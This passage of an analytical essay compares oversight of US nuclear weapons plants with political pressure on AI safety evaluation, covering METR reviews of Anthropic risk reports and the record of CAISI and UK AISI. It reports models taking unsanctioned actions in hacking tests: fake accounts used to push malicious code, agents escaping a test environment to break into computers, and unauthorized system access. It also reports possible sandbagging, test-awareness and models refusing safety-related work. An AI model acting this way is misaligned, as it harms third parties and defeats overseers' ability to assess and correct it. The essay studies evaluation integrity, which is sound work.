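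A House panel investigated nuclear weapons plants during the Reagan administration's weapons buildup. Panel member Ron Wyden said the buildup had created "a failed safety program" (Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*). In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that the board can't make rules or impose penalties. It can investigate, demand reports and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing.

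Those powers let outsiders challenge convenient assumptions like the one Parker made about cattle near Hanford. Designers of a plutonium plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina, assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that the department didn't assume this at its other plutonium plants, and asked for a written explanation.

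The secretary can still reject the board's recommendations. The department rejected one in 2019 about the tritium plants at Savannah River, but the board continued to press for safety upgrades and in 2023 asked for yearly progress reports. This kept the issue open, which Fowler's letter couldn't do, but only as long as the department kept answering.

The board caused some of its own weakness. Reviews in 2018 found that its members were feuding and staff morale was low. Congress responded by barring members from staying past their terms except to preserve a quorum of three. This made it easier to remove difficult members, but confirming new ones can take years. The board fell below a quorum in January 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left that October, which made Patricia Lee the only member. After a year without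 a quorum, the board lost its power to issue formal recommendations.

In mid-November 2026 the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* listed no nominee to the board. The administration had requested $45 million for the board for 2027, more than Congress had provided the year before (Exchange Monitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026)), so it would be too simple to say that the White House was trying to deprive it of resources. But the money pays for staff, who can't issue recommendations.

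### Who decides what the board may see

The law gives the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In 2018 the department issued an order that, according to Defense Daily, sharply limited the board's access to contractors. Congress amended the law in response, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials of access for the first half of 2025.

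On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials told field offices to get approval from headquarters before giving the board draft safety rules or any information the offices thought might be outside its authority. In their memo, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) published with its objections, the officials argued that the board is only advisory, that some buildings at weapons sites aren't nuclear facilities, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions.

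The first two points are true. On the third, the memo left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. Congress had already confirmed in 2020 that the board could see internal deliberations. The department may have honest concerns about executive privilege, but its reading lets the agency under review decide what the reviewer needs.

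In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and called its access problems the worst in its history. The board had been unable to review the electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. The testers' safety matters because stray electricity can endanger a weapon, a hazard Spray had spent years demonstrating. The dispute was still unresolved in November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described missing reports, schedules and databases from the Nevada site.

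The department was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and canceled four. The department says the project replaces paperwork with accountability for results. In a November letter to the department's inspector general, posted on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), critics objected that the project eliminates standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. If so, the results will be harder to check.

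### What outside standing changed

Peurifoy's warning got out only because a senator happened to visit, whereas the board can publish its own warnings and must tell Congress when the secretary denies it information. These powers make it easier to notice when officials stay silent than it was at Hanford. Nobody can say how many accidents they have prevented, because there is no comparable set of plants without a board.

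The board is outside the Energy Department but still not independent of the people it oversees. The president can leave its seats empty, and the secretary can withhold documents. These weaknesses can reinforce each other. Energy Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the board's vacancies didn't affect their daily dealings with it, but by April 2026, according to the board, some were citing its lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer requests.

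One of the eight denials concerned two projects at Pantex that the department's nuclear weapons agency had permanently exempted from basic nuclear safety requirements. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, and the agency replied that they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". Those reviews might show whether the agency's safety experts had good reasons to approve the exemptions or had gone along with what production required. Without them, the board could tell Congress that it hadn't seen the reviews but not why the experts had approved the exemptions.

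## Why AI safety evaluation is open to political pressure

Engineers have studied explosives and stray electricity for decades, so an outsider who obtained the Pantex reviews could check much of the reasoning. People who evaluate advanced AI have less established knowledge to rely on. They test a model, the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT, and decide whether it is too dangerous to develop further, release or use.

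Some AI safety evaluators work for the companies that build the models, and others work for nonprofits such as METR or government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The International AI Safety Report 2025, as quoted by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes "the absence of clear risk assessment standards". Evaluators therefore settle many questions themselves, and a preference for one answer can influence their choices without anyone lying.

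### Choosing threats and building tests

An evaluator starts by choosing which threats to test for, such as a model helping an amateur make a germ weapon, breaking into computer networks or working against its own developer. Nobody can test for everything, and an evaluator can leave out a threat without saying anything false. A government that wants a model for espionage may see hacking skill as useful and leave it off the list of dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at least treats this choice as something it has to defend. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" in its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

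Next the evaluator builds tests. Evaluators can't let a model help make a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, programming tasks and simulated networks, and they decide what counts as a failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to engage with safety-related work. An evaluator could reasonably call a refusal either open disagreement or obstruction. The paper reports both findings, so readers can decide for themselves, but a one-line summary for a minister would probably mention only one.

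Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate research have saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very useful. Evaluators then have to rely on softer evidence, such as the survey Anthropic used in February 2026 of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. The miscount was probably a mistake, but a single mistake affects the results more when a survey is small.

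### Twenty-one passes or twenty-seven

Elicitation is the effort and tools an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail at a task when given only a bare question, but succeed with better instructions, software tools or extra training. The number of attempts can also matter a great deal. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any one try will solve about 30 percent of the tasks with one try each and about 66 percent with three.

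Suppose a government sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards, at 24 of 40 hacking tasks. A model passes 21 with light elicitation and 27 with heavy elicitation.

| Tasks passed | Score | 95 percent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (light elicitation) | 52.5% | 37–68% | Below the threshold |
| 24 | 60% | 45–75% | Exactly on it |
| 27 (heavy elicitation) | 67.5% | 53–82% | Above it |

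An evaluator could defend either light or heavy elicitation. Light elicitation takes less work and is closer to what most users will do, while heavy elicitation is closer to what a hostile intelligence service will do. If a minister has promised to release the model this month, an evaluator who wants to help the minister can do so just by stopping elicitation early, and can still truthfully report that the model passed 52.5 percent of the tasks.

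This resembles deciding which fighters to count in Vietnam, where leaving out the militia kept the total low. Readers of that estimate could see that it gave no current figure for the militia, whereas a test score alone doesn't show how hard the testers tried.

Forty tasks is also a small sample. Even if the model passes 24 of them, its success rate on all tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent. Narrowing that range to five points on either side would take about 370 tasks.

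Someone therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof. By the same rough arithmetic, an evaluator who must be confident that the model is over the threshold before reporting a danger would need to see at least 30 passes, while one who must be confident that it is under the threshold before clearing it would need to see 17 or fewer. For any score from 18 to 29, the verdict depends on which rule the evaluator follows, and the test results can't determine which rule to use.

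Preferences can also affect how evaluators check the results. Suppose the model passes 25 of 40 tasks, or 62.5 percent, and the evaluator discovers that it found three of the answers online. Dropping those tasks is good practice, and it leaves 22 of 37, or 59.5 percent. But some of the 15 failures may be faulty too, perhaps because a simulated computer crashed. An evaluator who checks only the passes can bring the model below the threshold even if every result removed was faulty. Pillar's managers had a similar effect when they sent back only the unwelcome drafts.

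### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic had a real result close to a threshold. The company wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

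METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's wording accurately described its best guess, and the company had a reason to favor a lower estimate, but that wording was also more comfortable for the company.

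Better statistics might not have settled the matter. METR later estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty was assumed to be distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer could choose an assumption that produced it and defend the choice with a plausible chart.

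A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's list of changes since its previous report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A revision may well be an improvement, since people who set a threshold early can't foresee everything, but readers still need to know whether the company made it before or after seeing the results.

### The same verdict for different reasons

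The evaluator's final judgment may come down to a word or two. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

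Anthropic and METR gave similar ratings for different reasons, so a minister who saw only the ratings would wrongly think they agreed. The reasons matter more than the rating for anyone deciding what to build next, because limited capability stops providing protection as models improve.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer who knows about a veto might still soften the first draft, which would be bottom-up politicization and leave no trace. This review's bluntness suggests that any such softening was limited.

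Experts in this field often disagree even without political pressure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, then estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal of a pair. Agreement was 53 percent at first, little better than chance. It rose to 68 percent for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussing their disagreements with a colleague. It reached 77 percent on the 92 pairs that remained after excluding those without a clear gap in scores. Some researchers had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal.

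Discussion can produce agreement through conformity, but conformity can't fully explain the improvement here, because Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a separate discussion. Giving the job to an AI model would not have avoided the disagreement either, since the best one they tested matched the experts' preferences only 60 percent of the time.

Evaluators can at least measure a finished model, unlike a proposal. But if experts disagree this often, a disputed verdict is weak evidence that anyone distorted it. A leader can also get a preferred verdict without changing anyone's mind. If six of ten qualified people think a model is too dangerous, the leader can appoint one of the other four. As with Team B, the choice of people would largely decide the outcome.

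### Why a bent verdict could survive

An evaluator who wrongly clears a model may never find out, for the same reason that the old bombs' clean record proved little. If ten cleared models each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them causes one.

Smaller discoveries sometimes lead a company to correct its own evaluation. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic found that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The correction is to its credit, but it depended on the company noticing the gap and choosing to publish it.

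Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, but they came from the company whose model it was judging. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but it could decline individual requests. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, much as the auditors in Gujarat had.

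A model may behave differently during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed over whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. The first explanation would be better news for any developer, and the good behavior fits both.

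A model could also fail a dangerous task on purpose. METR used another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning and judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't deliberately underperforming. That evidence is useful, but the evaluator has to interpret it too.

Secrecy keeps others from checking these interpretations. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, and part of the difficulty is that the case for secrecy becomes stronger as the capability becomes more important.

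Competition adds production pressure. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that it pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Benton, who also worked on TASTE, had seen the work from inside but had also chosen a side and was about to join METR. A company can count the weeks lost to a delay, but nobody can point to the disaster that a cautious verdict prevented.

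### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into computers at Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

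OpenAI and the three researchers give different reasons for the firings. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

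Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the violations and the researchers have an interest in their own version. A company with valuable secrets may have a genuine reason to dismiss people who mishandle them. The firings also can't have changed METR's report on Hugging Face, which was already out, so they aren't evidence that anyone distorted an assessment.

They could still affect later ones. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee deciding what to tell an outside evaluator doesn't know which account is true either, and may say less to be safe. Whether that has happened is unknown. OpenAI could state exactly what its staff may share with evaluators, which would reduce the risk without revealing anything about the three researchers.

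### When the evaluator's own government builds the model

When a government office tests a private firm's model, the evaluators and the developers have different employers. UK AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 on August 4, 2026, and Anthropic later examined the transcripts and published its own account. Neither organization could fire the other's staff. The case was also politically easy because the firm was American and the British government hadn't built the model. A government could want a domestic firm to succeed, or want a reason to control one it dislikes, so it could press evaluators for either a favorable or an unfavorable result.

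If the government is building the model itself, the same leaders can set the schedule, the threshold, the evaluators' budget and the secrecy rules, as they did at Hanford. The public may never use the model, in which case no customer will discover an ability that the evaluators missed. Outside testers like METR can test it only if those leaders agree. An outside evaluator of a private firm's model risks losing access, while an evaluator inside a state program could lose their job and security clearance.

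Leaders in a race with a rival country can also argue that falling behind would be more dangerous than the model. They may be right, and testing the model can't settle the question. The evaluator's task is to report how dangerous the model is and let leaders weigh that against the danger of falling behind. But an evaluator who shares their fear may be tempted to make that judgment for them and call the model safer than the tests suggest.

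If Rovner's oversell model also applies to AI safety evaluation, leaders may ignore an unwelcome verdict in a fully secret program and press for new wording only when they have to show the verdict to others, such as a legislature voting on the program's funding.

### Running the test again

AI evaluators can repeat a test under different conditions, which most intelligence analysts cannot do. A second team can give the same model the same 40 tasks with heavy elicitation and find the six extra passes. Nobody could rerun the autumn of 1967 to see what the CIA would have written without pressure from Saigon. An agency could also repeat the forensic experiment on its own evaluators by giving two teams opposite hints about the score its leaders want.

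Evaluators can also keep complete logs. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

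Historians waited years for this much detail about the Vietnam dispute. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing files for an outside reader, which also shows the value of having one. But the company chose what to search and had its own model do most of the reading, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if METR or a government could repeat the search.

Publishing evaluation tasks can also cause problems, because developers may end up training later models on them and some tests of weapons knowledge would be dangerous to release. A government could solve much of this by giving the model, the tasks and the logs to a few outsiders with security clearances, but it would have to do so while the model still existed in the form that was tested.

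Logs also record only what evaluators did. A later inspector could catch evaluators who ran the heavy elicitation, got 27 passes and reported 21. But if they never ran it because they guessed that a higher number would be unwelcome, the logs would match the reported 21 passes.

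## The record of government AI evaluators, 2023 to 2026

The United States and Britain both set up offices in 2023 to test advanced AI models. Neither office can stop a company from releasing a model, so each depends on its technical reputation, the companies' cooperation and the attention of political leaders. The American office has had a much more difficult relationship with its country's political leaders than the British one has.

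### From safety institute to innovation center

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, placing it inside NIST, the government's standards and measurement agency. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. That November, according to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, it published its first joint evaluation with the British institute, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

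President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Staff could have taken this as a hint that warnings would be less welcome, but it was also an ordinary, openly announced change of policy, and the testing continued.

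The best-known assessments CAISI then published were of Chinese models. NIST (2025) reported in September that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI later assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and in May 2026 it published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These reports suited a government that wanted businesses to choose American AI, but slanted judgments in a few close cases could hardly have produced the gap NIST found between DeepSeek and the American models.

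A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the center had earlier tested DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, only for the results to "languish internally". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, during the change of administration, so confusion may explain the delay.

### A director replaced within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department told Mitchell that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports instead that the White House removed him after four days in the job, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon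 use its technology for every lawful purpose, and the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk.

Burns had not yet judged anything, so his removal can't have changed a finding. The government could also have had a legitimate reason for removing him, since a former Anthropic researcher would have been assessing Anthropic's models. But officials apparently knew where he had worked when they chose him. Staff who saw this could reasonably conclude that ties to Anthropic were now a liability. That would push evaluators to be harsher on one company's models, whereas the signal Lutnick sent in 2025 would push them to be more lenient on everyone's.

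Rovner counts the appointment of a pliant official as direct politicization, but nothing public suggests that Fall was pliant. In May he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). He resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Directors leave for many reasons, so his resignation is weak evidence for or against pressure.

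### The order to stop publishing

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Less than a week later, the details were gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link eventually redirected to CAISI's site. The removal may have been a clumsy reorganization of web pages, and the deleted details concerned agreements, not test results.

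The next step, Executive Order 14409, did concern results. Trump signed it on June 2, setting up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The order assigned this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, which would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Companies could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a model's wider release.

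A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Journal's account, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing and share results inside the government. Officials were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

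Both reasons have some merit. A detailed report on what a model can break into may help an attacker choose a tool, and several agencies publishing different scores for the same model could cause confusion. But the first reason justifies withholding the details more than it justifies withholding the overall results, and the second is a reason for agencies to agree on a score before publishing it. Some officials also told the Journal that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

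Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who had chaired the Senate's science subcommittee, objected in a letter dated June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open results helped American researchers and made businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models. His objection deserves more weight than an opponent's would, since he belonged to the president's party and shared its goal of winning the competition with China. But he was defending useful research and didn't allege that anyone had distorted it.

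### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June the government limited use of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to citizens. Anthropic then suspended all access to Fable, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zimmermann (2026) noted in July, in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, that the restrictions were export controls and that the government had lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards.

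CAISI is responsible for assessing whether such models are dangerous, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision. Yet Transformer describes the center as "only peripherally involved". In its account, the outcome depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former White House AI czar David Sacks. It repeats a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and Fall isn't on it. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

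If that account is right, this was neglect, much like Johnson's treatment of the CIA's papers on the domino theory in 1964. But Transformer also reports that Fall had either briefed officials on the model's abilities or been briefed on them himself, and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline.

That timing would also make sense if a test result had alarmed someone. Transformer's article argues for a stronger center, which is a reason for a little caution about its portrayal of the center as ignored.

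### The reports that came out anyway

CAISI still published some assessments of Chinese models after the June order. On July 17 it published one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and six days later it and its British counterpart published one of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

This selection is a problem for the security argument. CAISI (2026) publicly reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and that anyone running the model on their own computers can get around those safeguards. An attacker might find this information more useful than a score for an American model with stronger safeguards. The government could answer that GLM-5.2 was already freely available, so a warning protected more people than it endangered.

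*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that those American models were unnamed. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

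Lutnick and Sacks both promoted the result. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop and that Trump's light regulatory approach was working. The tests measured hacking and had no bearing on regulation, so Sacks was cherry-picking a real finding to promote a policy.

The GLM-5.2 report was less convenient for him. It put the model's hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. Britain's institute also found that month that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk during the year, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. CAISI could therefore still publish a result that didn't fit the claim of a comfortable American lead, and a foreign agency's work was consistent with it.

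### An informal line to the White House

The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the capability thresholds also remain secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether officials changed one after seeing a model's score.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, he had already ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because of that order, so the second renaming is probably less significant than the first.

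On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials and did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics told the AP they feared that someone could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of this.

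Others argued that the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Gates had earlier made the same argument for putting analysts close to policymakers, and the Mythos and Fable decision supports it, since the people who influenced that decision were those with access to the president. The arrangement's informality is more worrying, because a request made by phone may leave no record for an inspector to find, while a formal reporting line at least establishes who may ask for what.

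On November 24, the official web page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still showed the July report on GLM-5.2 as its news. The page also lists the center's duties, which include looking for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, with no matching duty for American ones, and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mixture of duties when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The center does have a duty to assess the capabilities of American systems, so nothing in the list forbids it from finding a domestic model dangerous.

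### How Britain's institute compares

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, though sources count CAISI's budget differently. The AP counts only CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the ratio at roughly ten to one but also credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations.

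The larger difference is in what the public can see. UK AISI publishes results for American models by name. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of one set of expert-level hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The UK government said when it presented the institute's first report on AI trends that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior in the institute's tests. In August 2026 the institute published its findings about Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. Because both statements are public, anyone can see that the later findings were worse.

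Transformer notes that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that the British testers found more, although an American agency under orders to keep quiet might have asked the companies not to mention its work.

UK AISI is close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. So an evaluator can evidently be close to political leaders and still publish. But Britain has had an easier test, because until 2026 the institute's published work covered only American systems, as Just Security points out. Both governments have been most comfortable publishing results about other countries' models.

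Chinese developers have begun making safety claims of their own. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). A week earlier the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot may have been anticipating what the state wanted, or may have reached the same view independently. Its claim is easy to check because it planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and test it.

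### Has anyone altered a finding?

There is no public evidence that anyone altered any of the American center's findings. In the table, suppression means withholding information from the public without changing it, as managers did at Hanford.

| Event | Closest label | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First renaming, June 2025 | Signal | Testing and publication continued |
| Delay of DeepSeek-R1 results, 2025 | Possible suppression | The cause is unknown |
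| Replacement of Burns, April 2026 | Signal | Commerce describes an ordinary change of plan |
| Removal of web page, May 2026 | Possible suppression | It concerned agreements, not findings |
| Order to stop publishing, June 2026 | Suppression | Officials had a security reason, and two reports still came out |
| Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Neglect | CAISI's tests may have mattered more than outsiders know |
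| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | None | It could have had many causes |
| Informal reporting, autumn 2026 | Opportunity for pressure | Two anonymous sources, and no known request to change anything |

None of these events involved direct pressure to reach a particular conclusion. The case would also not count as politicization under Rovner's rule for judging cases without a paper trail. Several sources describe officials stopping reports, but none describes officials pressing for a particular result.

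That is only mildly reassuring, because the publication order also removed the best way to notice an alteration. Before June 2026, a company or a foreign institute could compare CAISI's published score with its own. If someone softened an unpublished assessment of an American model in September, most of the few people who could notice the change would work for the same government.

### What the oversell model predicts

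Rovner's model requires a public commitment and a critical constituency. The administration has clearly made public commitments. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says the country is in a race and intends to win it. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, which also committed the administration to the idea that companies can largely police themselves.

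The opposition is less settled. The AP describes growing public anxiety about AI agents that escape control, and members of Congress have asked why the reports stopped. The lawmakers most worried about China may also belong to it. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by House chairmen that warned that Chinese models offered "near-frontier performance" at a low price and called for an American alternative. These lawmakers could use evidence that Chinese models are catching up, while Sacks wanted evidence that they aren't, so no score for Kimi K3 could please everyone.

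The incentives are clearer for American AI models. A finding that a leading model was dangerous would embarrass an administration relying on AI companies to police themselves, but only if the public or Congress heard about it. The theory of politicization therefore predicts that officials will withhold such findings for as long as they can. The record so far fits that prediction, but it fits a sincere worry about security just as well, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

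A better test would come if an accident or a congressional demand forced the White House to publish an assessment of an American model. Rovner would then expect officials to ask evaluators to remove caveats. Pillar would expect evaluators to have already softened some unpublished assessments without being asked. Evidence that officials had changed a score no outsider would ever see would count against Rovner.

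The administration's quarrel with Anthropic gives it a reason to want a bad verdict on that company's models and good verdicts on its competitors'. Such bias might show up in a comparison with Britain. If CAISI rated Anthropic's models as more dangerous relative to OpenAI's than UK AISI did, on similar tests with similar elicitation, the difference would need explaining. UK AISI has already published scores for named models from both companies, but the comparable American scores are missing.

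## How well safeguards for honest assessment have worked

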